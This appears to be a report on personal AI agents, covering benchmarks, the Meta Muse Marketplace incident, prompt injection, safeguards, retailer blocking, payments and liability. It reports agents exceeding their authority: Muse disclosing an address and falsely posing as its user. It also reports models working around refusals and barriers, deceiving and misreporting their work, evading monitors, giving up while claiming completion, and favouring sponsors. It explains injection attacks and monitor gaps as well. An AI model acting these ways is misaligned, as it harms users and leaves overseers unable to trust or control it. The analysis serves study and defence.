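### Waiting for the right moment

Sometimes the user has said what to do but not when, because the time depends on an event. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 100 such tasks on imitation websites. In one, the agent must watch a jobs page, apply if a new role mentions the software Kubernetes, and tell the user. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, so the agent succeeds only by continuing to wait.

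The researchers gave GPT-5.4 one of two tools. The first let it pause for a chosen time and then check the page again. The second let it name a condition to wait for, while ordinary software compared the page with an earlier copy every second and called the model only when something had changed.

| GPT-5.4's tool | Success, 10-minute tasks | Median cost | Success, 40-minute tasks | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
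| Wait for a condition | 75% | $0.23 | 69% | $0.48 |
| Sleep and look again | 68% | $1.17 | 56% | $4.65 |

With the sleep tool, the model often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, which explains much of the cost. It also tended to give up early, sometimes reporting that the event hadn't happened yet as if that completed the task. With the waiting tool, GPT-5.4 completed 92% of the tasks that needed only watching. On tasks that needed action, such as opening each message to look for an attachment, it completed 50% with the waiting tool and 60% with the sleep tool.

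Agents have a harder time watching for problems when nobody has told them what to watch for. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and Evolvent AI, has 200 simulated tasks that typically last about a month. In one, a user plans a trip to Japan with elderly parents. The mother's passport expires too soon and the father needs a doctor's letter for his insulin, but nobody points out either problem. About a fifth of all events happen without the agent being notified. For example, a flight may be delayed, and the agent learns of it only by checking the booking again.

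Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the seven models, with 32.5 points out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored 30.1. The agents routinely missed changes they weren't told about, so their plans became outdated. Opus 5 passed 52% of the checks in the first third of a task and 38% in the last third. The agents lost some points for breaking strict record-keeping rules that a real user might not care about, but missing a passport problem would ruin a trip even if the records were good.

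### Too early and too much

An agent could catch more of these problems by speaking up more often, but it would also interrupt more often. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in newer models. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses to everyday situations in which nobody had asked for help, and they could accept silence as the right response.

They accepted 72.9% of responses from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ten models, and 69.8% from Claude Opus 5.5. Across all the models, 61.2% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far. For example, an approaching trip might justify reminding the user about supplies, but not ordering them.

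The two leading models did nothing in about 30% of cases, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna did nothing in 2.5% and had only 51.8% of its responses accepted. Holding back isn't enough by itself, since the small model Qwen3.5-9B also did so fairly often and performed even worse than Luna. The annotators rejected about 28% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's interventions. At that rate, a user who heard from it ten times a day would find about three messages unhelpful. The rate for real users could be lower, because Pei and colleagues deliberately included moments when help would be premature, and the annotators were judging on behalf of imaginary people.

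Users also differ in how far they want an agent to go. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who wanted the agent to prepare material quietly, suggest an action or carry it out, depending on the task. Claude Opus 5 scored 65.1 out of 100 for useful work but chose the preferred level of action only 52.4% of the time. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol did more useful work but didn't match these preferences any better.

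Thirty people also read accounts of agents at work and rated their trust on a five-point scale. In one account, a language student had told the agent to ask before adding anything to the calendar. The agent later booked a suitable 15-minute review session without asking. After lapses like this, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points even though the outcome was correct, and a return to good behaviour restored only 1.27. Horvitz's calculation therefore needs to include lost trust, because an action can be what the user wanted and still make the user less willing to delegate.

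The same people were much more tolerant of work done in idle time. They accepted correct help 26.7% of the time when it competed with what they were doing, but they accepted help 97.8% of the time when the agent prepared it overnight or in another quiet period, even if it needed correcting. A draft that waits until morning does little harm if it is wrong, so an agent needs less certainty to prepare one.

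### Does more personal data solve the problem?

There is good evidence that a user's history helps an agent, though companies that sell personal agents also have an obvious reason to say so. In *π-Bench*, removing the earlier sessions that a task depended on lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 points across three models. Completion fell by only 2.5 points, because the simulated users supplied the missing details. In MyPCBench, Opus 4.6 worked out most of Michael Scott's habits from his records. Accurate memories can also correct a model's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, they corrected 38% to 43% of initially wrong answers to science questions and 72% to 87% of those to moral questions.

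The large improvement in Wu and colleagues' experiment came from giving the agent one relevant preference rather than a bigger archive. More records give an agent more chances both to find the right fact and to apply the wrong one. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions about plausible events that aren't in the assistant's memory, to test whether it will agree that they happened. An agent that fails might agree that a user liked a hotel in Lisbon when the user has never been there.

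Personal data can also make a model too agreeable. *PersistBench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy: stored beliefs or traits pull an answer towards the user's views when it should be neutral. In a study at Meta, which makes Muse, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to win agreement with doubtful claims (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Placing a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Conversations with a different person also raised it, while long impersonal text slightly lowered it. A more accurate profile would therefore not remove the problem. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1.

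An agent that agrees with a user's claim can end up treating it as a standing instruction. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes personal agents that rewrite a user's claim as guidance and then apply it to other subjects. Suppose a user remarks, while booking a cheap train ticket, that insurance is a waste of money. The agent saves "doesn't want insurance", and six months later it books a skiing holiday without medical cover. The agent has remembered the user's words correctly, and the user has no reason to check for cover until someone is injured.

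## Do agents stay within what their user has authorised?

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Meta's Muse deal with the buyers. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a price with a stranger, gave out Robb's address and arranged a visit. Within a day of the listing, the stranger was standing outside Robb's building late at night.

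### The sale of a keyboard

Robb had entered his building's address as the pickup location and asked Muse to handle inquiries, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). He chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse reply without asking him each time.

Muse accepted a buyer's low offer for the keyboard. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Muse told the buyer to come at a time when Robb was away. Robb told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, that Muse gave the buyer the address when he asked for it and sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when the buyer arrived. The Guardian, which read the messages and reported the case on 28 September, found that the buyer waited about 20 minutes before leaving without the keyboard. Muse told Robb about the visit afterwards,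 and he told it not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him.

Meta's David Singleton first replied that the company's past investigations of similar reports had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that this didn't explain Robb's case, but also that Robb's screenshots didn't prove Muse had overstepped. After a review, Singleton said Meta had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb went through the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had assumed that Muse needed separate permission to invite a buyer to his building, beyond its permission to answer questions.

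Both accounts can be true. Muse stayed within the setting, but its user hadn't understood everything the setting allowed. Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer. That should help with the misunderstanding, but it wouldn't fix everything that went wrong in this sale.

Muse treated permission to reply as permission to make a deal. A friend minding the listing would have asked Robb when he was free, because someone has to be home for a pickup. Meta's controls made this mistake more likely because they depend on the type of action. By default, Muse asks before sending an e-mail, yet a routine e-mail usually matters less than a message that invites a stranger to the user's home.

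Disclosing the address would have been a problem even if Robb had approved the price. Sellers usually give their address to one buyer, once they have settled on a time. Robb had supplied his so that Muse could arrange a pickup, and Muse gave it to someone he had never heard of. Arntz (2026), in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, advises people who let an agent manage a listing to meet buyers in a public place instead.

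Muse was also impersonating Robb when it wrote "Yep, I'm here!", and the statement was false. The buyer had good reason to believe it because it came from Robb's account. Permission to answer messages can't reasonably include making up where the user is. If Muse had identified itself as software, as Google promised Duplex would, the buyer might have asked to hear from Robb before travelling.

Finally, Muse didn't tell Robb in time. A message saying "I've agreed a price and he's coming tonight" would have taken a few seconds to read and wouldn't have delayed the sale. Robb could then have cancelled the visit, whatever he had allowed at the start.

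### Text that agents mistake for instructions

Robb's buyer got the address just by asking for it. Someone dishonest could instead try prompt injection, planting text in a message, web page or file so that an agent mistakes it for an instruction. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* gives OpenAI's example of an agent that reviews its user's e-mail and opens a message containing a hidden instruction to forward sensitive documents.

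The attack is possible because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's e-mail in the same form, as text in its context window. Developers train the model to follow the user's request and not instructions in the e-mail, but a cleverly written e-mail can sometimes overcome that training. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

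An agent is most exposed to attack when it can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages to the outside world. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A personal agent with access to an inbox has all three by default, and so does one that answers Marketplace inquiries from a seller's account.

The newest models resist these attacks much better than their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model behind Dots withstood 99.79% of automated injection attempts, up from 96.23%. The remaining 0.21% matters because attacks are easy to repeat. If someone sent one attack of this quality to each of a million agents, about 2,100 would succeed on average.

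OpenAI also tested Dots with fake inboxes. In each of 100 runs, a Dot received 500 e-mails, a third of them attacks designed to make it disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, attacking software repeatedly revised a single e-mail in response to the Dot's reactions, and it failed in all 2,638 valid attempts.

These are strong results, but they don't prove that Dots are immune. Attacks within a run aren't independent, so it is safer to count runs rather than individual attacks. Zero failures in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per run of 500 e-mails. The attacks also came from a version of GPT-Red, the program OpenAI uses to train its models to resist injection, so Astra may have been better prepared for them than for attacks devised by people.

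Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a more independent check using 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker therefore still has a realistic chance of succeeding against an agent with the wrong permissions.

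People hired to attack Dots posed as coworkers, shopping sites and other agents. They generally couldn't get a Dot to send data outside the company, but they found weaknesses in how it handled sensitive disclosures and when it asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the rules for when Dots should ask and says this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, but it acknowledges that some known vulnerabilities remain. It defends the launch by saying that exploiting them typically takes a lot of preparation, along with either advanced techniques or a user who has given the Dot very broad instructions. But many people want a butler so that they can give it broad instructions.

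### Working around a refusal

Many agents in Jang and colleagues' tests failed because they gave up at a slow page or an error message. An agent can also be too persistent and treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. If a colleague's folder returns "access denied", it may look for another copy of the file when it should stop and tell its user.

On 28 September, the day before it launched Dots, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had acted deceptively, taken actions without permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model didn't meet the company's standard for staying within scope, acting with authorisation and reporting its actions. OpenAI had expected it to be much better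 than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). A model can therefore get better at working without help and still be too unreliable about staying within its limits to be left unsupervised.

The cancellation is some evidence that OpenAI's checks work, since the company gave up a new product at a time of intense competition. But Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which has the same fault to a lesser degree. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces, starting each run just after the model had met a barrier, such as an access error or a content rule. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards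 used in its products, but 19% would still be too high for a human assistant.

Dots work for longer than earlier agents, but in OpenAI's tests, the time limit made little difference to how often GPT-6 Astra tried to get around barriers. It did so in 15% to 17% of runs, with limits ranging from four minutes to a simulated year. Very hard tasks may be more likely to lead agents to break rules. After two of its test models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI set its models hacking problems that were close to impossible and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

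Astra is also more likely to tell its user when it has failed. When OpenAI gave models a task that needed web search but disabled the search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention the problem in 77.8% of its final messages. For Astra, the figure was between 1.6% and 3.3%, depending on the settings.

Permissions that change are harder for agents to keep track of. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user's permission or the scope of the job changed partway through. Dots behaved correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. In another test, a Dot carried out a series of related tasks with different limits, and often had to infer those limits from business records and earlier decisions. It went moderately beyond its authority in 8.6% of runs when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten.

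None of these violations was severe, and OpenAI says a reasonable user might not strongly object to them. Its examples are editing a shared document and carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. But if an agent carries information between tasks, a colleague who asks why the user isn't free on Tuesday could learn about a clinic appointment. Dots also keep work and personal matters in one long conversation, and a regular user could easily give a Dot ten tasks in a few days.

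### What the safeguards stop

Companies that sell personal agents combine several safeguards, because each leaves gaps.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval steps | Actions the user would reject after reading the request | Actions under a standing permission; requests the user approves without reading | One for each action |
| Read-only tools for unasked research | Messages, purchases and changes that nobody requested | Wrong or manipulated suggestions; more reading than the user expected | None until the agent proposes something |
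| A separate monitoring AI | Actions that a second model recognises as unauthorised | Cases where it isn't clear what the user allowed | Few, unless it blocks legitimate work |
| An isolated computer | Damage to the user's own files and programs | Anything the agent does through connected accounts | None |

Approval steps work best for purchases, because the checkout page is an obvious place to stop and the price is on the screen. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta said at the November launch that every purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Messages are harder, because a single line such as "Sure, come at nine" can commit the user to something, yet few people would want to approve every line of a negotiation over the sale of a keyboard.

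OpenAI measured how much an approval policy helps, meaning written instructions that tell the model when to pause and ask, for example before a purchase. The company put models in imitation workplace apps with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted how often the models caused harm the user hadn't authorised.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
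|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data leaves | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented about four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions but fewer than half of its data leaks. For GPT-6 Astra, it made no clear difference to leaks. The policy probably worked better on transactions because a model can easily detect that it is about to buy something, but can disclose private data in an ordinary message without detecting that it should ask first. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke these failures, so the rates should be lower in everyday use. In the table, Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, so better training reduced harm more than the policy did.

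An approval step protects the user only if the user reads the request. The best evidence that people often don't comes from older software. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of respondents to an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. An agent's requests are more specific than "allow access to contacts", which should help, but there are also many more of them.

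Suppose a user delegates twenty errands a week and each needs two approvals. If 1% of the requests contain a mistake, the user will see one bad request about every two and a half weeks, among roughly a hundred good ones. As agents improve, bad requests become rarer and the user has even less reason to read each one carefully. Many people will turn off the prompts by choosing an option like "Allow Always", as Robb did. A company can therefore make its product less safe by asking for approval too often.

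It would help if agents asked less about routine steps and more about those with consequences that are hard to reverse. Robb could have let Muse answer questions about the keyboard's condition freely but required it to ask before giving out his address, which would have interrupted him only once.

Dots can use only read-only tools for research nobody requested, which prevents them from changing anything by mistake and doesn't interrupt anyone. A Dot might still read a misleading message and propose something foolish, so this limit doesn't make the research trustworthy. OpenAI tested for this by giving Dots notifications that encouraged unsupported conclusions or inappropriate actions, and found no misbehaviour in 151 tasks.

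*Meta launches Muse, an AI agent that books, fills forms and buys* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that Meta's main additional safeguard is Sentinel, a separate agent that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. A separate monitor is useful because it isn't responsible for finishing the errand. But a monitor that checked the message to Robb's buyer against Robb's settings would have found that he had allowed Muse to reply.

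OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, has a similar weakness. OpenAI tested it by editing records of its employees' Dots so that a permitted action became a forbidden one, for instance by deleting the sentence where the user gave permission. Auto-review generally recognised the forbidden actions, but it did slightly less well when the authorisation was ambiguous, which is also when users are most likely to disagree with their agents about what they allowed.

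OpenAI also has a monitoring system that looks for misbehaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra uses tools. It adds 20% to the computing OpenAI needs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, so it burdens users more through indirect costs than through interruptions. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, and its written reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, and overall Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. They still weaken the argument that a monitor will catch whatever training misses.

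Giving the agent its own computer did not protect Robb, because the harm came through an account he had connected on purpose. The separation also weakens once the user links the agent to a personal machine. Arntz's employer, the security company Malwarebytes, reported in September that a flaw in Muse could turn it into a back door to a Mac.

### What the agent has already read

A user can withdraw a permission, but the agent may already have used it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the account's whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Users can stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this doesn't automatically delete information a Dot has already received. They have to ask OpenAI separately to delete personal data.

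People may also reveal more than they realise when they connect an account. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) describes an early test in which Muse worked out where a user's family lived from an Amazon shipping address. The user had presumably connected the account for shopping, and the relatives never agreed to let Muse have their address. An agent that remembers relatives' addresses can send a birthday present without asking where they live, but it could also give an address to the wrong person.

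Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, says that Muse doesn't share conversations or data from the agent's computer with the company's advertising systems. That assurance doesn't address the risk that Robb ran into, where the agent sent data directly to a member of the public.

Arntz advises giving an agent the least access it needs for each task, and leaving automatic sending off if you only want help drafting replies. This is sensible, but it limits what the agent can do. Shipper's Dot could warn him that his new flight clashed with a proposed meeting only because it could read Slack messages he hadn't read.

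## Will shops, banks and the law let an agent act for its user?

On 20 September 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's agent, from its store. Customers who had sent the agent saw a pop-up saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had already asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and that Meta had declined. Muse could no longer buy from Amazon, even if it found the right product at a price its user had approved.

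### Why Amazon turns agents away

Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. It also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Its spokesperson compared Muse with a food-delivery app, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods, but it didn't respond when three news outlets asked about the block.

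A browser sends each website a short line of text, called a user-agent string, that names the software. If the string names an AI agent, the shop can admit it, limit it or block it. A shop can also list unwelcome bots in a public file called robots.txt, as Amazon did with crawlers from Meta, Google and others, according to Digiday's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*. Neither method works on software that presents itself as an ordinary browser. Amazon has a sound security reason to want agents labelled, because an unlabelled agent logging in with a customer's password looks much like a thief. But as long as shops use the label mainly for blocking, the companies that make agents have a reason to leave it off.

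Amazon also has money at stake. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). An agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle may ignore the sponsored ones. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) contrasts Amazon with Shopify, which provides software for online shops and welcomed Muse. TechSpot reports that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, and in October it stopped Musk's Grok Bot from placing orders. Yet Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to work with outside agents eventually if the "value exchange" is right, so part of the dispute is probably about who pays whom.

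Shops differ in how they treat agents. Walmart welcomes them, Coach and Gap let them browse but not check out, and Target sometimes blocks them by accident, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). American Express has warned customers that agents that sign in with a customer's credentials may no longer be able to connect. An agent might therefore be able to pay with someone's card but not sign in to check the statement.

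The consultancy Bain estimated in November that agents make just 0.4% of the world's online purchases. Blocks are only part of the reason. In a Visa test, 22 models failed about 43% of their runs at shopping tasks such as buying a television. In more than half of those failures, the agent bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements. Agents therefore made a wrong purchase in more than a fifth of all runs, which gives shops that have to handle the returns another reason for caution.

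### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the agent in its Comet browser. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of hiding the agent's activity and wrote that "Perplexity's trespass involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and, according to Mondaq, argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling.

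The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US law against hacking) and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using agents to enter Amazon's systems. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that a user's permission was not enough if Amazon had refused permission.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. The opinion by Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon. Its agent sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the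 agent as a tool. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping their agents to trespass.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon (2025) had complained in a letter to Perplexity that Comet didn't let customers add products to existing deliveries, and that it put their data at risk. The judges considered a worse shopping experience too abstract a harm. Amazon's expert described only one security risk that involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

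Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The underlying case is still undecided, and Smith explicitly said that different facts could lead to a different result.

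The ruling may not protect Muse or Dots. Both normally browse from a computer in their maker's data centre, so Meta's or OpenAI's machines do contact the shop's directly. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to admit any agent, and a footnote preserves the company's power to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead. Suing customers could drive them away, but Amazon could easily close their accounts.

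### How an agent pays

Where a shop does admit agents, it needs to know that the user really authorised the purchase. Gemini pays in the United States with Visa and Mastercard tokens through the Agent Payments Protocol, Rijo reports. Google published this set of technical rules in September 2025. Suppose a user wants a certain pair of running shoes if the price falls below $120 this week. In the original design, the purchase works as follows:

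1. The agent writes an "intent mandate", which records what it may buy, the price limit and when the permission ends. The user signs it with a cryptographic key, typically stored on a phone.
2. The agent finds the shoes for $112. The shop sends a cart with the exact product and price, and signs it as a commitment to sell on those terms.
3. If the user is available, they sign the cart as well. If they are asleep, the agent can proceed without them, provided that the cart fits the intent mandate.
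4. The agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number. The card network knows which card it stands for and can restrict it to a particular agent or shop, so a thief can do little with a stolen one.
5. A "payment mandate" informs the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The bank can then approve the payment, decline it or ask the user to confirm.

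Any later change to a signed record makes the signature invalid, so the shop can't raise the price afterwards and the agent's maker can't pretend that the user allowed $200. By contrast, Techlicious reports that Meta itself keeps the audit trail of what Muse does, so a user in a dispute with Meta would be relying on Meta's own records.

A spending cap written in the agent's instructions works only if the model follows them. If the cap is attached to the payment token instead, the card network can refuse the charge even if a malicious web page has made the model ignore its instructions. But a $120 cap wouldn't stop the agent from buying slippers instead of running shoes, and small mistakes can still add up unless there is also a monthly limit.

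### When the user disputes a purchase

A cardholder who disputes a charge normally starts with the bank, which asks the shop for evidence. Signed mandates improve that evidence, but card-network rules and the law still decide who bears the loss. In the United States, the likely outcomes for a credit card are:

| What went wrong | What the signed record shows | The user's likely position |
|---|---|---|
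| A thief used the card | No valid signature from the user | Federal law limits the user's liability to $50 |
| The agent spent more than its limit | A purchase outside the mandate | Good grounds for a dispute, but little case law |
| The shop sent a different product | A cart that doesn't match the delivery | A right to dispute the charge as a billing error |
| The agent chose badly within its limits | A valid purchase | Depends on the shop's returns policy or the payment company's protection |

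The second case is uncertain because the Truth in Lending Act defines unauthorised use as use by a person without "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Its drafters were thinking of a thief or a relative with a borrowed card, not software that the cardholder had connected on purpose. Debit card users may have less protection, since the Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally doesn't protect people from transfers by someone they gave the means of access to.

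Judging by Visa's test, agents are most likely to fail in the case in the last row, where a signed record also helps the shop more than the user. Matt Robb had granted the permission that Muse used when it gave his address to a stranger, and a signature on that permission would only have made it easier to prove that he had granted it.

### Why Gemini can't phone Indiana

Phone calls raise a different problem because the business has to deal with the agent as soon as someone answers. Gemini says at the start of the call that it is an AI, and businesses can opt out of its calls. Even so, Google doesn't offer calling in five states, including Indiana.

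The notice that Rijo quotes lists the five states without giving a reason. The most likely explanation is state robocall laws written decades ago. Minnesota and Indiana, for example, restrict machines that dial a number and play a recorded or synthesised voice. The person called must have agreed beforehand, or a live operator must get their consent before the message starts. An AI isn't a live operator, even if it identifies itself, and a garage hasn't clearly agreed to the calls just because it hasn't opted out. Nebraska requires a permit for such devices. Local laws have also limited Google's earlier calling service, Duplex. When it reached its 49th state in 2021, Google told The Verge that such laws were keeping it out of Louisiana.

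Federal law creates a further risk because the Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires consent before anyone calls a mobile phone with an artificial voice. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices. The law covers an agent's call to a plumber who takes bookings on a mobile, even though the call is an offer of work. Congress and the states wanted to stop automated sales calls, but their rules also apply when an agent calls to buy something for its user.

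### Who answers for a mistake

When an agent completes a purchase, US law usually treats the result as the user's own act. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, recognises contracts made by an "electronic agent" even if nobody reviewed what the software did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. According to the official commentary on the 1999 act, software is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly 27 years later. If a Dot orders ten chairs instead of one, the user is probably bound by that order.

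Section 10 of the act lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with someone else's software, such as typing 10 instead of 1 on an order page that offers no chance to correct it. It doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the user's own agent. Ordinary contract law may release a buyer if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake. A shop might suspect an error in an order for 1,000 chairs to a small flat, but it would have little reason to question an order for ten.

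*Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, shows how awkward this test is to apply to software. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program, found no knowledge of a mistake, and refused to treat the trades as void. That approach suits a program with fixed rules, but a language model works out each order afresh, and its developers had no particular purchase in mind. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should stop looking for intentions in software and hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards of care.

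Businesses are responsible for their own software too. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. So if a shop's agent offers a discount by mistake, the shop may have to honour it.

A user bound by a bad purchase could try to recover the loss from the company that made the agent, but the company's terms will usually limit its liability. OpenAI's US terms of use have capped its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For someone who has had ChatGPT Plus for a year, that is $240, less than the price of many flights. Amazon has accused Perplexity of disclaiming responsibility for data security in its terms. Some retailers have also added terms saying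 they aren't liable for purchases that go wrong because of AI, according to Slashdot. If all these terms hold, the user bears nearly all the risk of a mistake that only the agent's maker could have prevented. Courts may not enforce all of them, and the Ninth Circuit deliberately left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions under other laws.

European consumers have a simpler remedy for some errors, because they can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. That would cover the chairs, but not a hotel room or a flight booked for a particular date. The EU's new product-liability rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not the cost of a wrong booking.

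### Whom the agent serves

A human agent who buys for someone else normally has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put that person's interests first. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, bars such an agent from taking a benefit from the other side of the deal without that person's consent. If a butler took secret payments from the wine merchant, his employer could sue him. But the *Restatement* doesn't count a computer program as an agent, so this duty would have to fall on the company behind it.

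Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale, which could set Meta's interests against the user's. Suppose two hotels suit a user equally well. One costs $180 a night and pays Meta a 5% fee, and the other costs $170 and pays no fee. If Muse chose the first, Meta would earn $9 a night and the user would pay $10 more. The user would approve the purchase and might never learn about the second hotel. There is no evidence that Muse makes such choices, but an approval step would not reveal them if it did.

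Balkin proposed in 2016 that online companies should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of loyalty to the people whose data they hold. The case for such a duty is stronger for a personal agent, because it makes decisions with that data and its user can't easily check them. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a vague second duty would do little to change a business that earns its money from advertising. Their objection is stronger against a general duty of loyalty than against a specific ban. US rules already forbid mortgage brokers from earning more by steering borrowers into costlier loans, and a similar rule could forbid an agent's maker from earning more when the user picks one shop over another.

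Noam Kolt adds in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, such as pay, supervision and the threat of punishment, may not work on software that is fast, opaque and not motivated by money. They can still work on the company that trains and instructs the software.

### What happened when agents bought and bargained

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and colleagues gave models instructions of that kind, which set the company's interest in sponsored products against the user's interests. Most models put the company first in at least some situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much.

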